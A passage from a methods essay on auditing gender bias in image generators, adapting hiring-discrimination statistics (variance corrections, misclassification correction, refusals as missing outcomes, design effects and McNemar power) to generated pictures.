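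A study that varies several qualifications can partly test this. If only the variance differs, every qualification's effect should be smaller by the same proportion in the varied group. With a ratio of 1.25, a qualification with an effect of 0.50 in the uniform group should have an effect of 0.40 in the varied group, and one with an effect of 0.30 should have an effect of 0.24. If the second effect were 0.36, that would be evidence against the assumption.

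A study can pass the test even when the groups don't differ in variance. An employer who discounts everything on a Black applicant's résumé by a fifth would produce the same pattern as a larger variance, and most people would call that discrimination. Neumark thinks such a uniform discount is unlikely when a study varies many qualifications, but an employer who distrusts an applicant might well distrust the whole résumé.

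### Emily and Greg again

Few studies had varied their résumés in a way that affected callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan had done so to find out whether Black and white workers had the same incentive to acquire skills. Their higher-quality résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

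This could mean that employers pay less attention to Black applicants' qualifications. Neumark's alternative explanation is that employers think hidden productivity varies more among Black applicants. Using only those four rates, the method would give a ratio of about 3.4, but this depends heavily on an increase of half a percentage point. Neumark instead used individual résumé items, such as experience, academic honours and special skills.

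With the full set of controls, the estimated standard deviation was 1.26 times as large for African-American names. Since most applicants got no callback, a larger spread would have raised callbacks for African-American names and partly offset the discrimination against them. After correcting for this, Neumark estimates the discrimination at 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 in the usual analysis.

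The corrected estimate is too imprecise to show that discrimination was more than twice as bad as first measured. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, rose from 0.6 to 4.0 points, and the ratio of 1.26 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. In Neumark's other versions of the analysis, the corrected gap ranges from 5.4 to 9.0 points. The reanalysis does make it less likely that unequal variance created the original gap, because the estimated difference in variance is in the wrong direction to produce it.

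Neumark also applied the correction to sex and again found no evidence that employers called women back less often than men. This was a weak test, because Bertrand and Mullainathan had used male applicants almost only for sales jobs.

### Ten studies reanalysed

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the same correction to ten studies with suitable data, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The six hiring studies gave 13 estimates, all of which showed discrimination in the usual analysis. Only six of the 13 still did after the correction. These are some of the results, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

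| Country and group | Usual gap | Corrected gap | Standard deviation, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, African-American names | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern men | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 (1.0) | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Belgium, Turkish men | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Canada, Pakistani applicants | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
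| Canada, British applicants | −3.1 (1.1) | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Malaysia, Malay applicants | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

"Six of 13" understates the evidence for discrimination. The corrected gap for Pakistani applicants in Canada is slightly larger than the original, and it loses statistical significance only because its standard error is almost nine times as large as before. The Belgian result supports the objection better, because the estimated variances clearly differ and the gap disappears after correction. In Malaysia, the correction turns discrimination against Malay applicants into strong discrimination in their favour. This requires hidden productivity to be about nine times as spread out among Chinese applicants as among Malay applicants, so it seems more likely that the method's assumptions fail there.

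The four housing studies held up much better, and all of them still showed discrimination after the correction, mostly with similar estimates. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show fairly well, while an employer has to work with the person and cares about many things that no résumé mentions.

The evidence on sex is limited. Carlsson and colleagues reanalysed a Swedish study in which women got slightly more callbacks than men, and the advantage faded after the correction. Baert (2015), in *Field Experimental Evidence on Gender Discrimination in Hiring*, found no significant evidence of the Heckman–Siegelman bias in Belgian data, but Neumark and Rich note that the correction made Baert's estimate of sex discrimination smaller and no longer statistically significant.

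### Whether the variance effect is itself discrimination

If employers call back fewer women because they believe women vary less, a woman with the same résumé as a man loses an interview because of her sex. One could reasonably call that discrimination. Neumark prefers to separate this effect from a penalty for being a woman, partly because legal scholars haven't treated assumptions about variance as discriminatory, but mainly because it depends on the study's design. Sending stronger résumés could shrink or reverse the effect, whereas the penalty applies to real applicants of every quality.

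Neumark and Rich go further and say that the bias would vanish if a study's applicants matched the real ones. This looks too strong for the plain gap in callbacks. Suppose real résumés vary around a strength of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is still 1. Employers would then call back 24.0 percent of the uniform group and 26.6 percent of the varied group. This gap is smaller than the one between weak résumés, but it remains. It vanishes only if employers call back about half of all applicants, and few employers call back that many.

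A callback gap can therefore accurately measure the difference in how often two groups get interviews, yet poorly estimate how much employers mark applicants down for belonging to one of them. Most of the argument over the objection is about which of these a study should measure.

### A smile also has a threshold

Evaluators of image generators don't seem to have tested for this problem, so the rest of this argument extends the hiring case and uses invented numbers.

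Annotators record whether a person in a picture is smiling as yes or no, but smiling is a matter of degree. In a hypothetical example, expressions are scored from 0 for a deep scowl to 100 for a huge grin, and annotators count anything above 50 as a smile. Pictures generated from the prompts "a woman at a desk" and "a man at a desk" both have an average score of 40, with a standard deviation of 12.5 for the women and 10 for the men.

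The cutoff is then 0.8 standard deviations above the women's average and 1 above the men's. Annotators will find smiles in 21.2 percent of the women's pictures and 15.9 percent of the men's, for an attribute gap of about +0.05. This gap arises because the women's expressions vary more, not because the generator makes women more cheerful. If the annotators also counted faces below 30 as scowling, they would find scowls in the same percentages of the women's and men's pictures.

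Whether this matters depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know how often users will see a smiling woman or a smiling man at a desk, the gap of 0.05 is real whatever causes it, and it needs no correction for variance. A user who generates 1,000 pictures of a woman at a desk and 1,000 of a man at a desk will get about 53 more smiling women than smiling men.

The objection does apply if the evaluator takes the gap to mean that the average woman is smiling more than the average man. It also applies if the evaluator expects the same gap with other prompts, even if the new setting changes the average expression equally for women and men and leaves the standard deviations unchanged.

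| Setting | Average score, women and men | Women smiling | Men smiling | Attribute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a funeral | 30 | 5.5% | 2.3% | +0.03 |
| At a desk | 40 | 21.2% | 15.9% | +0.05 |
| At a party | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| At a wedding | 60 | 78.8% | 84.1% | −0.05 |

An evaluator who tested only weddings would report that the generator makes men more cheerful. The same reversal could occur between prompts that omit an attribute and prompts that request it, the two settings Zhang and colleagues compared. A change of sign between them doesn't necessarily mean that the generator adds smiles to women by default and then suppresses them when a prompt asks for smiling women.

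Even with equal variances, the size of a gap in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another. If both standard deviations were 10 and the women's average were always 2.5 points higher, the gap would be 0.02 at a funeral, 0.07 at a desk and 0.10 at a party, though its sign would stay the same.

The argument fits graded attributes such as apparent age, muscularity and skirt length, where an annotator has to choose a cutoff. It fits ties less well, because a tie is usually either present or absent. We could assume that a hidden "formality" score produces a tie when it gets high enough, but the pictures would give us no way to estimate that score's average and spread. It is better to report only the share of images with a tie for each prompt.

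### Measuring the spread directly

In a hiring audit, the economist sees whether the employer calls an applicant back, but not the employer's productivity estimate or the threshold it must meet. In an image study, the generator produces the whole expression and the people labelling the pictures set the threshold, so the evaluator can change the threshold or do without it.

The simplest way to compare the variance of the two groups is to run one prompt on many seeds and score the pictures on a scale instead of asking a yes-or-no question. With 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men at a desk, the evaluator could see whether the women's scores were more spread out even if the averages were about equal. An economist running a hiring audit can't do this, because employers don't send back productivity scores.

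Scores can still mislead. They have to mean the same thing for both sexes, because a program that rates an identical smile as broader on a woman would create a difference in averages. An average can also correspond to a picture that the generator never draws. If half the men score 20 and the other half score 60, their average is 40, but none of them has the mild expression that a score of 40 represents. Plotting the scores would reveal this.

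If a study has only yes-or-no labels, the evaluator can still check whether the result depends on the cutoff by having annotators label broad grins separately from smiles of any kind. If one sex is shown with broad grins more often but the other is shown smiling more often overall, neither result alone supports a claim that the generator makes one sex more cheerful.

The evaluator can also vary how strongly the prompt asks for a smile, much as Neumark varies the quality of résumés. The prompts might be "a woman at a desk", "a woman smiling slightly at a desk" and "a woman grinning broadly at a desk", and the same three for a man. If the men's smile rate rises more steeply on the Φ scale, the women's scores may be more spread out. Neumark's method would estimate the ratio of the two spreads from the labels alone.

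That estimate again assumes that the wording has the same effect on both sexes, which might not be true. "Smiling slightly" could raise the men's average from 40 to 50 and the women's from 40 to 54. If the pictures were scored, the evaluator could measure this difference instead of assuming there is none. The evaluator also wouldn't need to assume a normal distribution, because the scores would show its shape.

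Economists estimate the difference in variance mainly to remove it from their results, but in a study of image generators the difference itself may be worth reporting. Suppose a generator draws men of every age from 20 to 60 and draws every woman at about 40. The average ages are the same, but a user will find it much harder to get a picture of an older woman than of an older man.

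## Reading gender and attributes from an image

In a correspondence study, the outcome is easy to record because a callback either comes or doesn't. With a generated image, someone has to look at it and decide whether the cyclist is wearing a helmet and, if the prompt was gender-neutral, whether the cyclist looks like a woman. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and if they are wrong more often for one sex, a study can report a gap that isn't in the images.

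### People, CLIP, classifiers and judges

Most studies treat human labels as the truth. In Zhang and colleagues' work on GEP, agreement among the workers who judged the pictures was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators estimated how many pictures in each set of ten had a given feature. They agreed with one another at 0.91 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa, and an automated pipeline agreed with their consensus at 0.82.

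The drawback of human annotators is the cost. GEP's two settings required 14,400 answers for each generator, so most large studies use software.

The cheapest software method is CLIP similarity. CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are more similar when the caption fits the picture. To read gender, a program compares the picture with the captions "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and picks the better match. It picks one even if the picture shows an empty room. Reading clothing is harder. To detect a dress, for example, the program also needs a caption for pictures without one, and Zhang and colleagues found that "not a dress" doesn't work.

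A trained classifier learns a distinction from labelled examples. FairFace finds a face and estimates gender, age and race from it. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier for each garment on text alone, using 48 sentences that mentioned the garment and 48 that didn't. They could then apply the classifiers to images because CLIP gives captions and the pictures they fit similar representations. These classifiers put the six GEP scores (three generators in two settings) in the same order as the human annotators did, which CLIP similarity alone did not. They were much worse at ranking DALL-E 2's individual garments in the explicit setting, where many of the gaps were close to zero.

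The newest method is to show the picture to a vision-language model and ask a question, such as whether the person looks male or female. The question can be about almost any attribute. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, an automated judge's answers matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 pictures. The disagreements were typically about ambiguous figures, such as one with an obscured face, where the human was more willing to guess.

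### How errors distort a gap

Two numbers describe a reader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the attribute that the reader labels correctly, and specificity is the share of pictures without it that the reader labels correctly. The reader says "yes" to some pictures that have the attribute and, by mistake, to some that don't, so:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

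Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

If the reader is equally accurate on women and men, the last term is the same for both and cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one that guesses at random. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.85. If 12 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men wear ties, the true gap is −0.18 and the measured gap is −0.153. Error rates that are the same for women and men make a gap look smaller, but they can't create one, and they can reverse one only if the reader is worse than random.

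Unequal error can create a gap between women and men that isn't in the images. For example, if 30 percent of each group has an attribute, but the reader is better at finding it on women and also more likely to see it on women when it isn't there, the measured rate will be higher for women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
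| Correct "yes" labels | 0.95 × 30% = 28.5% | 0.80 × 30% = 24.0% |
| Mistaken "yes" labels | 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% | 0.02 × 70% = 1.4% |
| Observed share | 32.0% | 25.4% |

The study would report a gap of 6.6 percentage points where there is none. Generating more pictures wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the pictures are read. The same reader could also hide a real gap. If 38.5 percent of the men had the attribute, the observed shares would be equal.

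A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the damage by solving the equation for the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.27 / 0.90 for the women and 0.234 / 0.78 for the men, or 30 percent for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for language models that grade answers, and the arithmetic is the same for pictures.

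The error rates have to be estimated from a sample that people have also labelled, and separately for women and men. In the example, sensitivity averages 0.875 and specificity 0.965 across the two groups. Correcting both groups with these averages gives 33.9 percent for women and 26.1 percent for men, so the false gap grows from 6.6 to 7.9 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two language models on biology questions. A shared correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence, because the judge was much less reliable on one model's answers.

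Each separate correction needs its own human labels, and many of them. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with an observed share of 30 percent, it takes about 200 labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, however many unlabelled examples there are. If two shares were each estimated with only that precision, we couldn't distinguish a 6.6-point gap between them from zero.

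### Seven tools against human labels

With a neutral prompt, gender is the outcome, so the errors that matter are women read as men and men read as women. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, measured these errors for seven tools. They generated 20 pictures for each of 100 neutral prompts on each of three open generators, and two annotators labelled all 6,000. The annotators couldn't assign a gender in 12.48 percent of the pictures, because they showed nobody, several people, or someone whose face wasn't visible.

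All seven tools were less accurate on women than on men. The last column below applies the misclassification formula to a hypothetical set of clear pictures in which half the figures look like women.

| Tool | Women read correctly | Men read correctly | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures removed | Women reported if the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 0% | 46% |
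| CLIP-Prob | 94.3% | 99.7% | 19.1% | 98.1% | 47% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 37.4% | 96.5% | 66.2% | 45.1% | 20% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | 63.7% | 38.3% | 45% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 39% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 15.0% | 41% |
| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 45% |

Every tool would undercount women in a balanced set. The generators did produce more men than women, by 63.5 to 24.0 percent in the human labels, so the skew wasn't caused by the tools. But a study that used Face++ or MiVOLO could find a modest male default where none existed.

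High accuracy didn't guarantee a good estimate of bias. Lyu and colleagues scored each generator from 0 (equal numbers of women and men for every prompt) to 1 (only one sex for each prompt). CLIP-Prob, the most accurate tool in the table, overestimated the score of a generator called Dreamlike by 27 percent and ranked it the second most biased of the three generators, when it was the least biased. CLIP-Prob drops every picture for which CLIP's confidence is below 90 percent. This removed four-fifths of the clear pictures, leaving only three or four per prompt, and with so few, chance alone produces lopsided counts. A generator equally likely to depict a woman or a man would score about 0.18 on average with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four.

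MiVOLO's overall score for Stable Diffusion XL was the closest to the human scores, within 1 percent, partly because its errors on different prompts cancelled out. Its errors on individual prompts were larger than FairFace's.

Lyu and colleagues then built their own tool from the best parts of the others. It uses a face detector to drop unclear pictures, removes those with a second prominent person, crops the image around the figure and uses CLIP to classify the person's gender. Its scores were within 1.3 percent of the human ones for all three generators. Because they designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on these same 6,000 pictures, it may do less well on new ones.

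### Judges that agree and are still wrong

A common safeguard is to use more than one judge. Dai and colleagues used two, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, to label the pictures in IMPLICIT-Bench. Their labels matched for 77 percent of the pictures and were opposite attributes for only 0.8 percent.

Nearly all the disagreement between Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 was over whether an attribute was visible at all. In 20 percent of the pictures, Qwen3-VL assigned an attribute and GPT-5.4 returned "neither"; the reverse happened in about 2 percent. GPT-5.4 seems to have a higher threshold for counting an attribute as visible.

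Judges can agree and still be wrong. One of Dai and colleagues' prompts asked for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. Twelve people rated how stereotypical the picture was from 0 to 5, and their ratings averaged 0.42. The judges Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 both gave it a 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine even though the picture showed a woman. The judges usually did better on gender, where their scores tracked the human averages more closely than for most other kinds of stereotype.

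Vision-language models make similar mistakes about gender itself. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers whose gender nobody could tell, such as faceless figures. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess the person's gender, all four mostly said "male", even for jobs that women usually do. They called between 88 and 97 percent of the hairdressers men.

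A majority vote among those four models would repeat the error. Suppose a generator draws 100 hairdressers, 80 of them clearly women and 20 with their backs turned. A judge that labels 90 percent of the ambiguous figures as men would report 18 men, though nobody in the set is recognizably a man. Allowing an "unclear" label avoids this. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* included that option when it used three models to label 3 million cropped figures, and all three labelled about a quarter of the figures "unclear".

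Judges may also infer gender from the attributes a study is trying to measure. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink weakened the male associations inside the models. If a researcher uses such a judge to sort figures into women and men, then reports that the women wear more pink, the result is partly circular. Matched prompts avoid this problem because the prompt specifies the gender.

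### Whether to classify gender from appearance at all

Zhang and colleagues object to gender classifiers on principle, because a person's appearance doesn't determine their gender. They add that existing classifiers do poorly on transgender people. With matched prompts, an annotator records attributes such as a dress or a tie and doesn't have to judge anyone's gender.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept critics' objections to gender prediction but not the conclusion that the resulting measurements are worthless. They group the objections into three: assigning people a gender overrides their authority to say what it is, the software reinforces norms about how women and men should look, and its categories usually leave out anyone who is neither. For these reasons they call all gender prediction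 illegitimate, meaning that it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender.

Dong and Wang argue that measuring apparent gender can be valid even when identity is unknown. They give the example of a woman who walks into a computer science conference and sees a room full of apparent men. She doesn't know how anyone there identifies, but she has noticed something real. Much discrimination, such as street harassment, also depends on how people look to others. They therefore defend what they call imputation, which is prediction used only to describe or audit existing systems, with conclusions about groups and not individuals.

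Their case is strongest for generated figures. A generated nurse has only a perceived gender, with no gender identity for a classifier to get wrong, so nobody is insulted by being misgendered. Dong and Wang still see some harm, because each such study makes reading gender from appearance seem more normal.

Imputing gender from images can detect bias against women and femininity, but not bias against people who don't fit gender norms. *Beyond the Prompt* reports no androgynous figures among 15,000 hand-labelled pictures of hospital staff. A generator that drew half its nurses as very feminine women and half as very masculine men would get a perfect score in a headcount, even though it left out everyone in between.

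The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different studies. Dong and Wang think imputation is unjustified when a reasonable alternative exists, and Zhang and colleagues have supplied one for comparing how women and men are dressed. But that method can't show who appears when the prompt doesn't specify gender. To find out whether the prompt "a surgeon" usually produces a man, a researcher has to judge whether the surgeons in the images look like men.

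Scoring only attributes can also mislead when the generator doesn't follow the gender word in the prompt. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover", every picture they sampled showed a man. An audit that didn't check gender would record the men's clothes as those of women movers. That would correctly describe what a user receives for the prompt, but it wouldn't show that the generator depicts women in men's clothes.

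For studies that do impute gender, Dong and Wang recommend keeping the classifier's probabilities instead of rounding each one to "woman" or "man". If a classifier gives each of 100 figures a 60 percent chance of being read as a man, rounding yields 100 percent men, while averaging the probabilities yields 60 percent. Averaging works only if the probabilities are accurate, which the researcher has to check against human labels.

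### Refused, empty and ambiguous pictures

When a generator refuses a prompt, there is no image to check for the attribute, so the outcome is missing. It is also missing when an image shows no people or a figure of unclear gender. Correspondence studies don't have this problem when an employer never replies, because they count silence as no callback. Researchers usually exclude missing outcomes from image audits, which is safe only if those outcomes would have resembled the rest.

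Missing outcomes hardly matter when there are few of them. *Beyond the Prompt* replaced 68 of its 15,000 pictures because they showed either no one or both a man and a woman. Even if all 68 had produced the same outcome, the overall result would have moved by less than half a percentage point.

Nano Banana 2 is much harder to assess because it returned no image for 21.2 percent of Dai and colleagues' requests with neutral prompts. If an attribute appears in 30 percent of the returned images, its share across all requests could be from 23.6 percent (if none of the missing images would have shown it) to 44.8 percent (if all of them would have).

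Nano Banana 2's refusals weren't random, either. It refused 44.0 percent of requests in the race category, 29.9 percent in religion and 19.0 percent in profession. On all three seeds, it refused a prompt describing a bartender who had just taken a customer's order. GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3 percent of the same requests, so the two generators' average scores are based on different sets of prompts.

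Unequal refusal can create a gap between women and men, much as unequal reading error can. Suppose a researcher requests 1,000 pictures of a woman at the beach and 1,000 of a man, and the generator would put 300 of each in swimwear. A safety filter then blocks half of the women's swimwear pictures and none of the men's. Among the pictures that arrive, 150 of 850 women (17.6 percent) and 300 of 1,000 men (30 percent) are in swimwear. The attribute gap is −0.12, although the generator produced equal numbers of swimwear pictures before filtering. Requesting replacements until 1,000 pictures of women arrive doesn't remove the gap, because the filter blocks swimwear pictures among the replacements too.

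Refusals can also hide a generator's tendency to draw one gender. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, the generator Titan G1 v2 refused nine of 75 prompts, mostly those for authority figures. If it would have drawn men for those prompts, the share of men in its remaining pictures understates its tendency to draw men.

Dai and colleagues advise researchers to report refusals for each type of prompt, to compare generators only on prompts they answer, and not to fill in missing pictures with guesses. A study of matched prompts should also compare the refusal rates for the woman prompt and the man prompt as a separate result. A refusal is easy to record and clearly leaves the user worse off, so it is closer to a missing callback in a hiring audit than anything in the pictures is.

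## How many prompts and how many images

Pictures cost very little to generate and to label with a model. Dai and colleagues generated each Qwen-Image picture in about 48 seconds on one data-centre chip, and used GPT-5.4 to label all 16,479 pictures from their benchmark for about $20. Human labels cost more, but still not much. Zhang and colleagues paid 17 cents for every ten answers, or about $245 for the 14,400 answers they needed per generator.

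Five pictures from one prompt provide less independent evidence than five pictures from different prompts, because they share a scene. Four replies from one employer also tend to be alike, because they concern the same vacancy. Most advertisers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study called nobody, so the second, third and fourth résumés sent to such an advertiser added little information.

### Why 80 pictures can count as 36

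Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two pictures from the same prompt are no more alike than two pictures from different prompts, and 1 if all pictures from a prompt agree about the attribute. With m pictures per prompt, the variance of an estimated share grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of pictures by the design effect gives the number of independent pictures that would be equally informative. For each gender word, GEP's neutral setting has 5 pictures of each of 16 contexts, or 80 pictures. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 80 pictures are as informative as about 36 independent ones.

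| Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Total pictures | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 36 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 12 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 51 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

Sixteen prompts can never be worth more than 16/0.3, or about 53 independent pictures, however many seeds the researcher runs.

A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for at least one benchmark. Dai and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole sets of prompts, keeping the three seeds for each prompt together. One of their judges found a lean towards the stereotype in 71.6 percent of cases, with an interval from 70.0 to 73.0. If all 5,493 cases had been independent, the interval would have been about ±1.2 points instead of ±1.5, which implies a design effect of about 1.6 and a ρ of about 0.3. The bootstrap is easier in practice because it doesn't require knowing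 ρ beforehand.

The penalty is usually smaller for an attribute gap than for a single share. A prompt set in the snow probably produces more gloves on women and men alike, and subtracting one share from the other removes that effect. The penalty for the gap depends on how much the gap changes from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, 70 percent of women and 50 percent of men wore hats on horseback, compared with 10 and 30 percent at a table. There, ρ is about 0.38 for the women's pictures alone, but only about 0.1 for the scores of the woman–man pairs if the pairs don't share seeds. With that lower ρ, 80 pairs spread over many such contexts, five to each, would give about as much information as 58 independent pairs.

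The penalty applies when someone treats 16 scenes as evidence about scenes in general, as most readers will. It doesn't apply if the researcher only wants to know about those particular prompts. For example, a company that sells a tool with 16 fixed scenes can treat them as the whole population.

### When to add seeds and when to add prompts

The variance of an average gap has two parts:

variance = (variation of the true gap between prompts) / C + (variation between seeds) / (C × S)

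C is the number of prompts and S is the number of seeds per prompt. Adding seeds reduces only the second part, while adding prompts reduces both. So if every picture costs the same, the best way to estimate an average over a broad class of prompts is to use as many prompts as possible, with one pair of pictures for each.

Extra seeds are a reasonable substitute when good prompts are scarce. Wu and colleagues used one seed for each of 51,219 suitable captions from the COCO photo collection. They had only 418 from another collection, so they used five seeds for each, as they did for their 811 sentences about professions.

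With only one seed per prompt, researchers can't tell whether two prompts' images differ because of the prompts or by chance. They need at least two seeds per prompt to separate these explanations, and more to say anything about an individual prompt.

Sharing a seed within a matched pair helps, but reusing the same few seeds for every prompt is risky. Gupta and Brown ran the same 20 seeds across all their jobs, wordings and versions of Stable Diffusion. If one of those seeds tends to produce close-up portraits, that tendency affects hundreds of their pictures, and adding more jobs won't average it out. Drawing a new seed for each pair avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

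### How much one seed reveals about a prompt

Dai and colleagues measured how consistently each scene leaned towards a stereotype. The leans from two different seeds had a correlation of 0.62. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores, to estimate the reliability of an average over k seeds:

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.62 and three seeds, this gives 1.86/2.24, or 0.83. Five seeds would give 0.89 and ten would give 0.94, so most of the improvement comes from the first few seeds.

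The denominator is the design effect again. When pictures from one prompt closely resemble each other, a few of them are enough to learn about that prompt, but more of them add little information about prompts in general. The correlation here is higher than the 0.3 implied by the bootstrap, probably because the bootstrap figure covers only scenes the researchers had already selected for leaning the same way, and counts each lean as a yes or no.

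Even with a reliability of 0.83, a scene's measured lean depends partly on chance. In the retest on new seeds, the average lean of the selected scenes fell from 1.73 to 1.20, on a scale based on the judges' scores from 0 to 5. Of the 259 selected scenes that one judge had originally found to lean towards the stereotype, 66 percent did so again.

Wu and colleagues also ran a single caption, about a person watching balloons fall, on 1,000 seeds. With neutral, feminine and masculine versions, that made 3,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The objects in the neutral pictures were again more similar to those in the masculine pictures (0.773 on average) than to those in the feminine ones (0.733). An unlucky choice of seeds therefore can't explain the result for that caption. But the result is almost no evidence about other captions, so the test with one seed and 51,219 captions is more important.

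Many published figures for a single prompt use far fewer pictures. Gupta and Brown made 20 per job with GPT Image-1, and they warn of margins of error around 20 percentage points. Men appeared in 35 percent of its pictures of nurses, but the confidence interval runs from about 14 to 56 percent. The model depicted all 20 construction workers as men, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for that result. The "rule of three" is a better guide in such cases. If something never happens in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so women could still make up as much as 15 percent of the model's construction workers.

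With 100 pictures per job, the margin of error for each job is at most about 10 points in the Stable Diffusion versions. Combining all 2,000 pictures from a version reduces the margin to 1.8 points, but only for the 20 jobs tested. The margin for jobs in general is much larger because 20 jobs are a small sample. If the share of men varied between jobs with a standard deviation of 25 points, that margin would be about 12 points.

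### McNemar's test

When each woman's picture has a matching man's picture, the usual test of a difference is McNemar's. It ignores pairs in which both pictures show the attribute and pairs in which neither does. If b is the number of pairs in which only the woman's picture shows it, and c the number in which only the man's does, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If gender made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time.

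In the Washington audits that Heckman discussed, the white tester alone got the job 46 times and the Black tester alone 14 times, so the statistic is 32²/60, or 17. The other 181 audits don't enter the calculation. The two earlier examples with pictures both had a gap of 0.05 in 1,000 pairs. With 50 discordant pairs, all in one direction, the statistic is 50. With 300 in one direction and 250 in the other, it is 4.5, which barely passes the test.

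Economists and sociologists find it hard to decide in advance how many matched pairs to send in an audit study. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, show that a test's chance of detecting a real difference, called its power, depends on both the size of the gap and the share of discordant pairs, in which the two members get different results. For a given gap, power is lower when more pairs are discordant. Their calculations use data from an audit of how a misdemeanor arrest record affects hiring.

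For 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent threshold, a standard formula gives:

pairs needed = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

D is the share of discordant pairs and d is the gap. Suppose an attribute appears in 35 percent of the pictures of women and 25 percent of the pictures of men.

| Design | Discordant pairs | Needed for each gender | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | – | 329 | 658 |
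| Paired, pictures loosely related | 40% | 312 | 624 |
| Paired, pictures closely related | 16% | 123 | 246 |

If the two pictures in each pair were independent, 42.5 percent of pairs would be discordant simply because individual pictures vary. A shared seed reduces the number of pictures needed only if it lowers that figure. At 40 percent, the reduction is very small. At 16 percent, with 13 percent of pairs differing in one direction and 3 percent in the other, the study needs over 60 percent fewer pictures.

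It isn't clear which of these is typical of image generators, because pictures that share a seed can be nearly identical or quite different. The discordant share probably also differs between attributes. With the commercial generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, Dai and colleagues could use a seed to vary the request but not to set the starting noise, so pairing pictures by seed on such a service may have no benefit.

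A researcher can estimate the share of discordant pairs with a pilot of 100 pairs, which takes an afternoon. Such a pilot is much harder to run with employers. Whatever the discordant share, detecting a smaller gap requires more pairs. With 16 percent of pairs discordant, halving the gap from 10 points to 5 raises the requirement from 123 pairs to about 500.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so 123 pairs from one prompt support conclusions only about that prompt. For studies that also include a neutral prompt, Vuolo and colleagues give formulas for Cochran's Q test, which compares three or more matched versions. They also cover the Stuart–Maxwell test, which is for outcomes with several categories, such as whether a figure wears a suit, a uniform or a T-shirt.

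### How much of a GEP score is noise

Chance alone pushes a GEP score above zero, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose an attribute appears in 9 percent of pictures for both women and men, and a study has 80 pictures of each. The measured gap will vary around zero with a standard error of:

√(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 80) = 0.045

The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error. So a generator that responded to both prompts in the same way would still show an average gap of about 0.036.

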